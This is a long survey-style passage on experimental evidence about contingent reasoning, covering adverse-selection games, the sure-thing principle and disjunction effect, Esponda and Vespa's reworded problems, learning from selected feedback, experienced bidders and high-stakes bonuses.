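Brocas and Carrillo (2022), in *Adverse Selection and Contingent Reasoning in Preadolescents and Teenagers*, gave the version with two sellers of known value to 261 pupils aged 11 to 17 at a private school in Los Angeles and to 71 undergraduates. The sellers were robots with treasure chests. Each robot valued only the upper compartment of its chest, while the buyer also had the key to the lower one. The buyer made the same offer to both robots.

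Suppose the upper compartments of the two chests hold 20 and 50 points, and each lower compartment holds 20. If the buyer offers 20, she gets only the less valuable chest and gains 20. If she offers 50, she gets both, gaining 20 on the more valuable chest and losing 10 on the other, for a total gain of 10. She should therefore offer 20 and give up the more valuable chest.

About 11% of the sixth- and seventh-graders, the youngest pupils, chose optimally throughout, allowing for an occasional slip. This rose to 50% in the eleventh grade and 70% among the undergraduates. Even among the sixth-graders, about three quarters always offered the lowest amount that one of the robots would accept. A common mistake was to make the higher offer every time, which bought both chests even when buying only one was better. Participants needed only simple sums and had no time limit, so difficulty with arithmetic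 is unlikely to explain many of the mistakes.

Pupils who were better at repeating digits backwards, a test of working memory, also tended to choose better. This was true after controlling for age, though the relation was weaker in rounds where the buyer had to give up the more valuable chest.

Brocas and Carrillo also ran a small test of the effect of certainty. After the paid rounds, participants answered one question about two certain sellers and another in which they faced one of two sellers without knowing which. Only the certain version was answered correctly by 14.5% of participants, and only the uncertain version by 8.4%. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than the one Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found. Participants were also more confident about their answers in the certain version. These questions were unpaid, and the uncertain one came after a dozen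 rounds of practice with two certain sellers, which may have helped people list the cases.

### Why the results differ

Certainty helped in all three experiments, but by different amounts and under different conditions. Differences between the participants may explain some of this variation. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues recruited online workers, many of whom struggled with a single known value. Brocas and Carrillo's undergraduates solved the simplest problem far more often. With two sellers, 70% of them chose well, compared with 47% of the online workers even after practice with one company. The Ohio State students may likewise have found two cases manageable without help.

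The problems also differ in how much the cases conflict. In the company problem, the best price for one company is the wrong price for the other, so a buyer who thinks about only one case can easily bid the wrong price. In two thirds of the Ohio State questions, the same choice was best whoever applied. In those questions, an employer with one job who thought only about Ann would still have chosen the right wage, so had little to gain from being certain that Bob would apply too. If this is the explanation, certainty should help most in the one-job questions where the best choice depended on who applied.

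The disagreement is partly about what counts as contingent thinking. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues call the difficulty buyers still have with two companies of known value computational. Brocas and Carrillo reply that the buyer still has to work out what each seller would accept, imagine the result of a different price, and combine the answers. They consider this the same reasoning that the uncertain problem requires, and think certainty only makes the cases easier to picture.

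Martínez-Marquina and colleagues proposed a test that could help settle the matter. The buyer would name a price for two companies, as in the certain treatment, and a random draw would decide which company counted for payment. This is the uncertain problem in different words. If buyers did better with the new wording, the benefit would have to come from seeing the cases laid out as real companies, because the payoff would be as uncertain as before.

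## Rewording the problem and tests of the sure-thing principle

Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore the states in which their options lead to the same outcome, and choose as if one of the remaining states were certain to occur. It follows that voters should vote as if their vote were pivotal, and traders should place a limit order as if it had filled. People who follow the principle should make the same choice whether or not they are told which states matter, so experimenters can test whether people follow it by changing only the wording of a problem.

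Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. More generally, an option that is better if an event occurs, and at least as good if it does not, is better overall. Savage wrote that hardly any other principle of choice "finds such ready acceptance".

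### The disjunction effect

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) described choices that violate the broader form of the sure-thing principle. In one problem, people imagine that they have taken an important exam and can buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open. More people chose to buy the holiday when told they had passed, or when told they had failed, than when they did not know the result. Someone who would buy the holiday after either result has no reason to pay $5 to wait.

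In another problem, people had played a gamble with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and could play it again. About 69% played again if they knew they had won and almost 60% if they knew they had lost, but fewer than 40% did if they did not know the result. Tversky and Shafir suggest that people need a reason to act. A winner might feel able to afford a loss, and a loser might want to win the money back, but someone who does not know the result has neither reason and may be reluctant to think through both cases. They support this with the observation that people obeyed the sure-thing principle once they knew what they would choose after each outcome.

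The averages from the gamble are weaker evidence than they look. If some people would play again only after a win and others only after a loss, many could refuse without breaking the principle when they do not know the result. The effect has also been hard to reproduce. Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, list two later experiments. In one, by Kühberger and colleagues, 72% played again after a win, 47% after a loss and 48% without knowing the result. In the other, by Lambdin and Burdsal, the figures were 63%, 45% and 41%. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, reports that in a 2021 repetition by Ziano and colleagues, the effect was at least as strong as before in the holiday problem, but the results for the gamble did not match the original.

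Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Many participants defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. Moreira and Wichert collect the results of this experiment and later ones by Croson, by Li and Taplin, by Busemeyer and colleagues, and by Hristova and Grinberg. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, ran a similar experiment with 72 students. The table shows how often players defected.

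| Experiment | Other player had defected | Other player had cooperated | Other player's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% |
| Croson | 67% | 32% | 30% |
| Li and Taplin | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 97% | 93% | 88% |
| Xin and colleagues | 80% | 70% | 64% |

In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, only 3% of players cooperated with a defector and 16% with a cooperator, so at least 81% would have defected in both cases. By the sure-thing principle, they should also have defected when they did not know the other player's move. Only 63% did, so at least 18% broke the principle if their choices were otherwise stable. The same calculation gives at least 9% for Busemeyer and colleagues and 2% for Hristova and Grinberg. It gives no minimum for Li and Taplin or for Xin and colleagues, but their results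 fit the principle only if some people would defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, which would be odd. The effect also varies with the payoffs. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven versions of the game whose averages match Li and Taplin's, and the defection rate for an unknown move was below both rates for known moves in only four of them.

Kindness towards the other player could explain part of the effect. Xin and colleagues used choices and response times to estimate each player's initial leaning towards cooperation, separately from the preference that builds up during deliberation. Players leaned less towards cooperation when they knew the other player had defected. But their average leaning was the same whether they knew the other had cooperated or didn't know the other's move, so the initial leaning cannot explain why they defected more often when they knew the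 other had cooperated.

In *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, Croson (1999) gave players no information about the other player's move but asked some of them to predict it. The first two figures in her row are therefore for players who expected defection and players who expected cooperation. Niederle and Vespa report that players who made a prediction were much less likely to cooperate. Being asked to predict gave them no new information, so it must have changed how they thought about the game.

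### One problem in two presentations

In their 2024 article, Esponda and Vespa applied this approach to five well-known problems, giving each in its ordinary presentation and in a "contingent" one. In the contingent presentation, participants were told what they would earn in the states where their choice made no difference, and then asked what they would choose if one of the other states occurred. They committed to an answer before learning anything about the state, so they had the same information in both presentations.

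The voting problem is a simpler version of the one from 2014. A jar holds seven white balls and three black ones, and the software draws one. If the ball is white, both computers vote White, and if it is black, one votes White and the other Black. The participant also votes, and earns $5 if the majority vote matches the ball's color. Voting Black therefore earns $5 for certain, while voting White earns it 70% of the time. Only 15.2% of participants voted Black in the ordinary presentation, compared with 54% in the contingent presentation, which asked how they would vote if the computers disagreed.

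In the auction problem, a participant bids against a computer that is equally likely to bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A participant who wins gets $5.50 minus that payment, and one who loses gets $3. Bidding $5 instead of $4 changes the result only if the computer bids $4.50, in which case the participant gets $1 instead of $3. In the ordinary presentation, about a third of participants bid $5 or more. When the experimenters asked for a choice that would apply only if the computer bid $4.50, the share fell to 12.9%.

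The other three problems are famous paradoxes from decision theory, which economists usually explain by unusual preferences. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. Participants choose one bet from each pair:

| Pair | Bet | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue pays $10 | Red or blue | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Blue pays $10 | Yellow or blue | $0 | $10 | $10 |
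| Blue pays nothing | Red | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Blue pays nothing | Yellow | $0 | $10 | $0 |

Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is blue. If we ignore that case, both pairs offer the same choice between $10 on red and $10 on yellow. Yet people typically choose "yellow or blue" from one pair and "red" from the other. Both of these bets have known odds (60 and 30 balls out of 90), so the usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds.

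This pattern violates a postulate of Savage's that Esponda and Vespa call separability. Under separability, changing the payoff for blue by the same amount in both bets should not change the choice between them. Separability follows from two simpler requirements. The first, the sure-thing principle, is that people choose between the full bets as they would if they knew the ball was not blue. The second is that what they would choose if the ball were not blue does not depend on what blue would have paid. People whose choices from the two pairs conflict must violate at least one. The contingent presentation shows which, because people choose directly between red and yellow for the case where the ball is not blue. Anyone who still reverses their choice there violates the second requirement, because they are responding to what blue would have paid.

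Maurice Allais devised the remaining two problems. In the common-ratio problem, participants choose between two bets on a ball drawn from a jar of 12 red, 3 yellow and 85 blue balls. One bet pays $4 if the ball is red or yellow, and the other pays $5.30 if it is red. Participants then choose between the same bets with a jar of 80 red and 20 yellow balls, so the $4 bet is certain to pay. Setting aside the blue balls turns the first choice into the second, but many people choose the $5.30 bet with the first jar and the certain $4 with the second.

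In the common-consequence problem, a ball is drawn from a set of 89 blue, 10 yellow and 1 red. One option pays $100 million if the ball is red or yellow, and the other pays $500 million if it is yellow. In one question a blue ball pays $100 million under both options, and in the other it pays nothing under either. These payoffs were imaginary.

The table shows how often participants made the mistake or gave inconsistent answers. It covers 742 students, each of whom saw one problem in one presentation.

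| Problem | Ordinary presentation | Contingent presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 84.8% | 46.0% |
| Auction | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Ellsberg | 57.7% | 27.8% |
| Allais, common ratio | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Allais, common consequence | 19.1% | 28.6% |

The rise in the last row is not statistically significant, but the wording did affect people's choices. In a version with real payoffs of $10 and $20, about 40% of people gave inconsistent answers in each presentation. In the ordinary presentation, most of these people showed Allais's pattern, choosing the safe option when blue paid and the risky one when it did not. Most showed the reverse pattern in the contingent presentation, so that presentation does not always reduce inconsistency.

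### How many people changed their answers

To count how many individuals broke the sure-thing principle, Esponda and Vespa gave all five problems to another 131 students, first in the ordinary presentation and then in the contingent one. Between the two presentations, 19.9% of students changed their answers in the auction and about 46% did in the voting problem. In the Ellsberg problem, 72.5% changed at least one of their two answers. Niederle and Vespa's survey gives 42% for the Ellsberg problem, but that figure comes from an earlier draft and covers only the pair in which blue pays $10. In the common-consequence problem, 30.6% switched between consistent and inconsistent answers, so at least that many broke the principle.

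These figures probably overstate how many people have trouble with contingencies, because some would change their answers even if the wording stayed the same. This is especially likely in the Ellsberg problem, where someone who expects the urn to hold as many yellow balls as blue ones has no reason to prefer red to yellow and might choose at random. A person who tossed a coin for every answer would change at least one of the two answers 75% of the time.

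But chance cannot explain all the changes in answers. Random changes would not favour one colour, yet in the groups that saw only one presentation, the share choosing red when blue paid $10 rose from 25.4% to 52.4%. In the voting problem, 55 of the 103 students who had voted for the wrong colour switched to the right one, while only 5 of the 28 who had been right switched to the wrong one. The difference was larger in the auction, where 80% of those who had bid too much corrected their bids and only 2% of the others made a new mistake. Among another 101 students who saw the contingent presentations first, the share who still gave conflicting answers ranged from 20.8% in the auction to 69.3% in the Ellsberg problem.

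### Knowing which states matter

In the contingent presentation, Esponda and Vespa told people when their choice mattered and asked them to choose as if that case had occurred. To separate these two kinds of help, they gave a third presentation to 71 students at another university. They laid out the payoffs and told the students when the choice would matter, but then simply asked for a vote or a bet.

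| Problem | Ordinary | Payoffs explained | Contingent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, wrong colour | 84.8% | 77.5% | 46.0% |
| Ellsberg, inconsistent bets | 57.7% | 43.7% | 27.8% |

Explaining the payoffs made no statistically significant difference in either problem, but asking people to choose in the relevant case did. Esponda and Vespa conclude that people go wrong mainly because they don't put themselves in a situation that has not happened, even when they know it is the only one that matters. The voting results support this well, and they fit the 2014 experiment, where many people who correctly answered a question about a split vote kept voting as before.

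The Ellsberg results are less clear. The explanation accounted for 14 of the 30 percentage points by which inconsistent answers fell, and with only 71 participants the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Asking for a choice in the relevant case also simplifies the options. In the voting problem, anyone who realises that a split means a black ball is left choosing between $5 for certain and nothing.

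### The voters who still chose the wrong colour

Even when the contingent presentation directed voters to the right case, 46% voted White. By Niederle and Vespa's definition, this experiment gives no evidence that these people failed to think contingently, because the help did not lead them to the right answer. Perhaps they could not work out what a split vote implied, or doubted that the computers' votes meant anything. Some may have wanted to vote for the more likely colour for its own sake. Niederle and Vespa conclude that other cognitive limitations also contribute to bad votes.

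However, a person who fails with one kind of help can succeed with another. In the 2014 experiment, only about a quarter of participants voted badly when they could see the computers' votes. The rules were slightly different, but the comparison suggests that some of the 46% could have made the inference from a split they had seen. On the other hand, the 54% who voted Black probably include some who did so without understanding why, since a guess between two colours is right half the time.

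Even people who consider the right event may learn too little from it, as the experiment with bags of coloured balls showed. To measure how strongly people reacted to a ball that they saw or only supposed, Aina and colleagues estimated α in

stated odds on a bag = (correct odds)^α.

A value of 1 is correct, and lower values mean that people react too weakly. The estimate was 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.70 for those who considered both colours and 0.63 for those who supposed one. If a ball is three times as likely to come from one bag as from the other, the correct probability is 75%, and these estimates imply answers of about 70%, 68% and 67%. Only the gap between seeing a ball and supposing a single colour is statistically significant on this measure, but the sizes of the errors follow the same pattern.

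Considering both colours therefore did not cause the extra error, and sometimes removed it. Suppose that 70% of the balls in bag A are blue and 70% of those in bag B are orange. A blue ball is then as strong evidence for A as an orange ball is for B, and people who considered both colours were about as accurate as those who saw one. The extra error remained when the two colours were not equally informative. If 95% of the balls in A are blue and 30% of those in B are, a blue ball means a 76% chance of A, but an orange ball means a 93% chance of B. In about one in seven pairs of answers about such bags, participants treated the two colours as equally strong evidence. Participants' errors grew as the difference between the true strengths increased.

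Supposing a colour also made answers less coherent. A blue ball and an orange ball cannot both make bag A more likely than it was before the draw, or both make it less likely. Participants' answers implied one of these impossible results in 14% of cases when they supposed one colour at a time, compared with 6% when they saw the ball and 8% when they considered both colours together. Low effort is an unlikely cause, because people spent slightly longer on answers about a single supposed colour than others did on balls they had seen, even though those answers affected the bonus only if that colour came up.

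Before collecting these data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists whether people would be more accurate if they considered both colours in advance or if they saw the ball first. Only one expected people to do worse when they considered both colours in advance. Fourteen expected them to do better, and the rest expected no difference.

In Esponda and Vespa's contingent presentation, people are asked to suppose a single event. Aina and colleagues found the largest errors in this condition. The results are compatible, because Esponda and Vespa compared supposing an event with having no prompt, while Aina and colleagues compared it with seeing the event. A limit order could be reworded to include the question, "If your order fills, do you want the asset at 40?" The trader with the losing order would then think about a fill, but might still lower the estimated value too little and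 say yes.

### Mistake or preference

Voting for White in the voting problem is hard to defend as a preference because it lowers the chance of winning the same $5. The Ellsberg problem leaves more room for disagreement. People who dislike unknown odds might choose "yellow or blue" because exactly 60 balls win. If they have to suppose that the ball is not blue, they might choose red, because they know how many balls are red but not how many are yellow. They apply the same dislike of unknown odds to both descriptions of the bet, and may see no reason why their answers should agree.

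Esponda and Vespa reply that the contingent presentation still states what blue pays, so people who want to take the blue ball into account can do so. Many people stop taking it into account, which suggests that they had difficulty setting it aside by themselves and did not want it to affect their choice. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since the wording might also lead people to overlook something they care about. Niederle and Vespa accept that a change of answer does not show which answer is closer to what the person wants, though economists often trust the one given in the simpler presentation.

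People's consistency across problems is further evidence. In a longer experiment, 119 students faced several versions of each problem. In the contingent presentation, those who satisfied separability in the Ellsberg problem also tended to satisfy it in the common-consequence problem, with a correlation of 0.48. Esponda and Vespa found no positive correlation in the ordinary presentation. If ordinary choices reflected a stable wish to violate separability, the same people should have violated it in both problems. But the correlation in the contingent presentation could also arise because some students were more careful than others. Esponda and Vespa also found correlations of about 0.4 between the voting, auction and common-ratio problems, and taste can hardly explain a wrong answer in the first two.

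A more direct test would be to ask people whether they want to follow the sure-thing principle, show them where their choices conflict with it, and let them revise either one. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) developed a method of this kind for other principles of choice. Niederle and Vespa knew of no direct test for the sure-thing principle when they wrote their survey in 2023. If people changed their bets to fit the principle, we could call the original bets mistakes by their own standards. If they gave up the principle and kept their bets, a preference would better explain the bets.

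People might also understand the principle and want to follow it, but find the thinking it requires too much trouble. Esponda and Vespa cannot rule this out. Martin and Muñoz-Rodriguez (2022), in *Cognitive costs and misperceived incentives*, tested a related idea with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which experimenters use to measure how much a person values something. The owner of an object states the lowest price she would accept, and a random draw then sets the price. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the object.

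The seller's best answer is the object's true value to her, and the sure-thing principle shows why. Suppose the object is worth $3 to her and the drawn price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $6. Asking for $4 instead of $3 changes nothing if the drawn price is below $3 or above $4. If the drawn price is between $3 and $4, she misses a sale that would have earned her 50 cents on average. This happens one time in six, so asking for $4 costs her about 8 cents on average. A seller who does not focus on prices between $3 and $4 may ask for more than the object is worth to her, as she would in ordinary bargaining.

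Martin and Muñoz-Rodriguez predicted that people would understand the mechanism better if understanding it became easier or more profitable, and that making it easier would reduce mistakes more reliably than making it more profitable would. Data from an earlier experiment and from new treatments supported these predictions. Niederle and Vespa describe the help participants received as directing them to the relevant contingencies. This help improved understanding as much as learning from feedback did.

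These results suggest that the mistakes depend partly on how much effort the problem takes to understand, and do not reflect a fixed taste or a complete inability. However, people can also misread the rules, for example by thinking that they will receive the price they state. The earlier working paper *Misperceiving Mechanisms* models both a poor grasp of the rules and trouble with contingent thinking, so better answers alone do not show which of the two the help corrected.

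## Whether feedback, experience and higher stakes correct the error

Feedback had mixed effects in these experiments. It more than doubled the share of optimal voters in the jar problem, but traders who had to imagine the price hardly improved over 20 rounds. These participants learned the colour of the ball or the value of the asset after every round, whatever they had chosen. People outside the laboratory often find out less. A building firm learns what a job costs only if it wins the contract, so the costs it sees depend on its own bids.

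People can still learn the right lesson from data selected in this way. If the trader with the limit order at 40 keeps a record of the assets he buys, he will find that they are worth 33.3 on average, which shows him that the order loses money. The record is misleading if he uses it to judge a different price, because a different set of sellers would have sold at that price.

### Learning only from the companies you buy

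In the company problem with values from 0 to 100, suppose that the company is worth 30 more to the buyer than to its owner, instead of 50% more. An offer of B succeeds with probability B/100 and buys a company worth B/2 + 30 to the buyer on average. The buyer's expected profit is

(B/100) × (30 − B/2),

which is highest at an offer of 30.

Suppose a buyer knows how often each offer succeeds but sees a company's value only after buying it. He assumes that the companies he has bought are typical of all companies. If he believes that the average company is worth V to him, he expects a profit of (B/100) × (V − B) from an offer of B, so he offers V/2. The table shows what happens when his first offer is 40.

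| Offer | Average value of the companies he buys | His next offer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 25 |
| 25 | 42.5 | 21.25 |
| 21.25 | 40.6 | 20.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |

The buyer settles on an offer of 20. The companies he buys at that price really are worth 40 on average, and 20 is the best offer for someone who expects 40 at any price. He thinks an offer of 30 would earn 3 on average, less than the 4 he earns now. In fact it would earn 4.5, because better companies would also accept the higher offer. He could discover this by trying several offers and recording the results of each separately, but he sees no reason to.

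This resting point is an example of behavioural equilibrium, which Esponda (2008) introduced in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit what the player observes, but the player overlooks the link between what other players know and how they act. What a player observes depends on their own choices, so their choices and beliefs have to be consistent with each other.

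Esponda's main result is that this kind of naivety makes adverse selection worse, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. Adverse selection means that owners tend to sell mainly the less valuable companies, which discourages buyers. Full feedback would reverse the buyer's error without removing it. In the example, a buyer who saw the value of every company, sold or not, would learn that the average is 80 and offer 40, like a fully cursed buyer. He would buy too often, whereas a buyer who sees only the companies that were sold buys too seldom.

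In *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) extended the approach to people with any kind of mistaken model of their surroundings. Such people settle on whichever of the beliefs they consider possible fits their observations best, even if none of those beliefs is true.

### A committee that sees only the projects it approves

*Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018) tested whether people notice that their data are selected. In each of 100 rounds, a participant and two computers voted between a risky project and a safe one. The risky project paid $5 if it was good and $1 if it was bad. The safe project paid between $1.25 and $4.75; the amount changed every round, and the participant saw it before voting. The risky project was good a quarter of the time, but participants did not know this or how often the computers made mistakes. They saw the votes after every round,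 but learned whether the risky project was good only if the majority had chosen it.

For 68 participants, the computers voted at random. For another 66, both computers always voted for the risky project if it was good, and each voted for it a third of the time if it was bad. In the second group, the computers could disagree only if the risky project was bad, so participants should always have voted for the safe project.

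A naive participant would instead learn to vote for the risky project whenever the safe one pays less than $3. Suppose she already does this, so that she votes for the risky project half the time. Good projects always go ahead, because both computers vote for them. Bad projects go ahead a third of the time: one time in nine because both computers vote for them, and two times in nine because the computers split and she votes in favour. Since there are three bad projects for every good one, half of the projects she sees go ahead are good. A risky project with an even chance of success is worth $3, so her experience confirms her threshold.

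| | Computers vote at random | Computers are informed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threshold | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Naive threshold | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Average threshold chosen | $1.90 | $2.29 |

The first two rows assume that people are risk neutral, although the correct threshold with informed computers is $1 whatever their attitude to risk. The last row covers the roughly four fifths of participants who kept the same threshold for the last ten rounds. Including everyone hardly changes the averages, which become $1.88 and $2.26 (Esponda and Vespa, *Supplement to “Endogenous sample selection”*, 2018).

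Participants should have been more cautious when the computers were informed, but they were bolder. Only three participants in that group correctly explained the best policy in writing. On average, the group put the chance of a good project at 48%, close to the 56% in the rounds where they had seen the result and far from the true 26%. They also thought the project was good 45% of the time when their own vote decided the outcome, though in those cases it was never good.

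Selection accounts for only part of this mistake. A naive participant who saw the result of every risky project, including those the committee turned down, would learn that a quarter are good and choose a threshold of $2. That is still too high, because the participant ignores what can be inferred from a split between the computers. Seeing only the results of approved projects raises the naive threshold to $3.

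Participants did not move their thresholds all the way to $3, and their reactions to individual rounds suggest why. A bad result lowered a participant's threshold by about 9 cents if their vote had been decisive and by about 2 cents otherwise. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the median participant gave decisive rounds four to five times as much weight as others. The extra weight helped only a little, because participants were decisive in just a third of rounds. They seem to have felt more responsible for the results of decisive rounds without realising that the other results were irrelevant.

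Almost no one reasoned correctly in the new problem, whereas 47% voted optimally in the jar problem with feedback. But participants in the jar problem both knew the computers' rules and saw every ball, so the comparison does not show which kind of information mattered. The new problem was also easier in one respect, since participants only had to keep track of how the project turned out when their own vote had decided the matter. They had little to gain from doing so, because the naive policy earns about 94% as much as the best one. Yet participants with random computers had similarly small incentives and ended up close to the right threshold.

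### A spare ball that gets worse over time

*The Times They Are a-Changing* (Araujo, Wang and Wilson, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants saw all the relevant values at the end of each game, but had to notice that the best choice depended on timing. Three players each held one of four balls, worth between 1 and 100 points, and the fourth ball was spare. In each of the first two rounds, players who did not yet know their ball's value had an even chance of learning it, and anyone who still did not know learned it in the third. On learning the value, the player either kept the ball or swapped it for the spare one, whose value they did not know.

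Players who find that they have a bad ball will swap it, so the spare ball tends to get worse. Before anyone moves, it is worth 50.5 on average. The first player has an even chance of learning their ball's value and then an even chance of finding it worth 50 or less, so the second player faces a one-in-four chance that the spare ball is a reject. Rejects are worth 13.25 on average, because the experimenters made very low and very high values common. The spare ball is then worth

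¾ × 50.5 + ¼ × 13.25 = 41.2,

and the second player should keep any ball worth 42 or more. The exact standard that the first player uses makes little difference. It is enough to understand that people keep good balls and give up bad ones.

The table shows the lowest value that players who moved first were willing to keep in games 11 to 20. The last column comes from a one-player version, in which nobody else can make the spare balls worse and the right answer is 51 in every round.

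| Round | Prediction with three players | Chosen with three players | Chosen with one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 47 | 55 |
| 2 | 35 | 43 | 54 |
| 3 | 28 | 39 | 54 |

The averages move in the right direction, but the players fall into two groups. In the twenty-first and last game, about a third of the players lowered their standards as the game went on. Most of these had done so since the sixth game, the first in which the experimenters asked for a standard, and many could explain why to others. Most of the remaining players used nearly the same standard in every round.

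Over the session, those who ignored time became less willing to swap in general, even when they moved first in the first round and nobody could yet have touched the spare ball. They had noticed that swaps often turned out badly, but not that late swaps were the problem. The buyer who settles at 20 makes a similar mistake by averaging the results of all his offers together.

More information about the other players did not change the pattern. Araujo and colleagues showed some groups everybody's choices after each game and let other groups discuss the game before the last round. About a quarter of participants in these discussions explained why the spare ball gets worse, but average behaviour did not change significantly. Another version had no other players, and its rules removed the best spare ball after the first round and the next best after the second. Again, only a third of participants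 lowered their standards. Difficulty inferring what other people know therefore cannot fully explain the error.

These results limit what we can conclude from the success of sequential treatments. The players could see which round it was, but they still had to imagine what others had done in earlier rounds. They could not tell from the round alone what had happened to the spare ball, whereas voters who saw a split vote knew the colour of the ball in the jar.

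### Building contractors and card dealers

Perhaps students fail because a session of an hour or two is too short. In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) invited construction executives, who averaged more than 20 years in the industry, to bid for the right to supply an item of unknown cost. The lowest bidder won and earned their bid minus the cost. To break even, a winner among four bidders had to bid 0.6ε above their estimate, whereas in the sealed-bid auctions with signals within ε of the value, they had to bid the same amount below it.

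| Four bidders | Executives | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per auction | −$1.01 | −$0.37 |
| Equilibrium profit | $5.42 | $5.02 |
| Winning bids too low to break even on average | 67% | 66% |

The executives showed little sign of learning during the session. With seven bidders they rightly raised their bids, but the slight increase was not enough, and their losses grew. Their profits were far below the equilibrium level, so long experience had not protected them. However, one session with a handful of executives is too little evidence to conclude that they bid exactly like students.

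The executives' bids responded sensibly to their estimates, so Dyer and colleagues reject the suggestion that the executives were not trying. They think contractors survive by using rules of thumb that depend on detailed knowledge of their market and do not carry over to an abstract auction. Contractors can also sometimes renegotiate a job that turns out badly. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, a follow-up by Dyer and Kagel (1996), identifies industry mechanisms that let contractors escape the winner's curse even after bidding too low. Where such mechanisms exist, contractors can stay in business without understanding what winning implies.

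Experience did carry over in an experiment with people who buy and sell sports cards. In *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, Harrison and List (working paper 2007, published 2008) recruited dealers and other visitors at a card show in Tucson for a sealed-bid, common-value laboratory auction. After at least ten practice auctions, each person made one bid that counted. When four people with equally good information competed, dealers bid an average of 0.93ε below their signals and non-dealers only 0.40ε below. Breaking even required bidding 0.60ε below, so on average only the dealers avoided the winner's curse.

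In other auctions, one bidder knew the object's exact value. Dealers are used to being the better-informed side, but the experimenters assigned roles at random, so many dealers had to bid against such an insider. Facing an insider made them about 24 percentage points more likely to bid above the break-even level, although they still did so less often than non-dealers. The average size of their mistakes did not increase significantly. Bidders also need to be more cautious against an insider, so a rule that works among equally informed bidders can fail here even if they apply it just as carefully.

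Harrison and List conclude that dealers have learned a rule that works beyond their own market, as long as their role is familiar. Selection may also partly explain the dealers' success, because people who regularly overpay for cards are unlikely to remain dealers. An experiment that compares dealers with other visitors cannot separate the effect of learning from that of selection. The same problem affects laboratory studies of very experienced bidders, which often leave out people who went bankrupt in earlier sessions.

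### Bonuses worth a month's income

Most of these experiments pay a few dollars for a good decision, so people might not be trying hard enough. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this explanation for several reasoning errors with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than the median participant's monthly income. Participants also answered questions with no bonus.

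Their test of contingent reasoning was the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 3, 8, green and brown. A friend claims that every card with an even number is green on the back. Participants must turn over only the cards that could show whether he is lying. The answer is 8 and brown, since an even number behind the brown card would disprove the claim. Many people choose the green card, which cannot disprove the claim whatever its number. In a more familiar version, participants enforce a minimum drinking age in a bar and have to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

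| | Bonus of $1.30 | Bonus of $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards, correct answers | 19% | 14% |
| Bar, correct answers | 59% | 62% |
| Cards, average time | 175 seconds | 227 seconds |
| Bar, average time | 106 seconds | 135 seconds |

Participants worked longer for the larger bonus but did not do significantly better. The sample was large enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 3 percentage points with the cards and 14 with the bar. Across all the tasks, an extra minute of thought was associated with only about one more correct answer in a hundred. Participants were very confident in their answers to the two versions of the puzzle (6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7), so many had no reason to look for a different approach.

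Like voting and bidding, the puzzle requires people to imagine what they cannot see and ignore the cases that make no difference. The green card is irrelevant much as a person's vote is when both computers already agree. But nobody in the puzzle acts on private information, so participants have nothing to infer from others' actions, as they would from a split vote or a winning bid. They also do not have to weigh probabilities or payoffs. And they can fail by misunderstanding what "every card with an even number is green" rules out, a mistake that has no counterpart in an auction.

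The gap between the card and bar versions also does not identify a failure of contingent thinking as Niederle and Vespa define it, because the bar version makes the rule familiar but does not direct people to the cases that matter. The experiment is good evidence that extra effort alone does little to help people solve this kind of logical problem. It is weaker evidence about bids and votes, where a person with a large sum at stake might also ask for advice, practise or decline to take part.

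## Evidence from markets, college applications and insurance

Oil companies, investors and college applicants also have to think about events that may not happen, and they have far more at stake than most participants in experiments. Records of their choices seldom show whether they think about these events.

A company that keeps overpaying for oil leases may have ignored what winning implies, but there are other possible explanations. Its geologists may have been too optimistic about every tract, including those it lost, its managers may have liked the gamble, or the price of oil may have fallen. Similarly, an investor who loses money when orders fill may simply have forgotten to cancel them. A sequential treatment could separate such explanations by telling a company that its rivals have all bid less and then letting it decide again whether to pay the same price, but nobody does this outside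 the laboratory.

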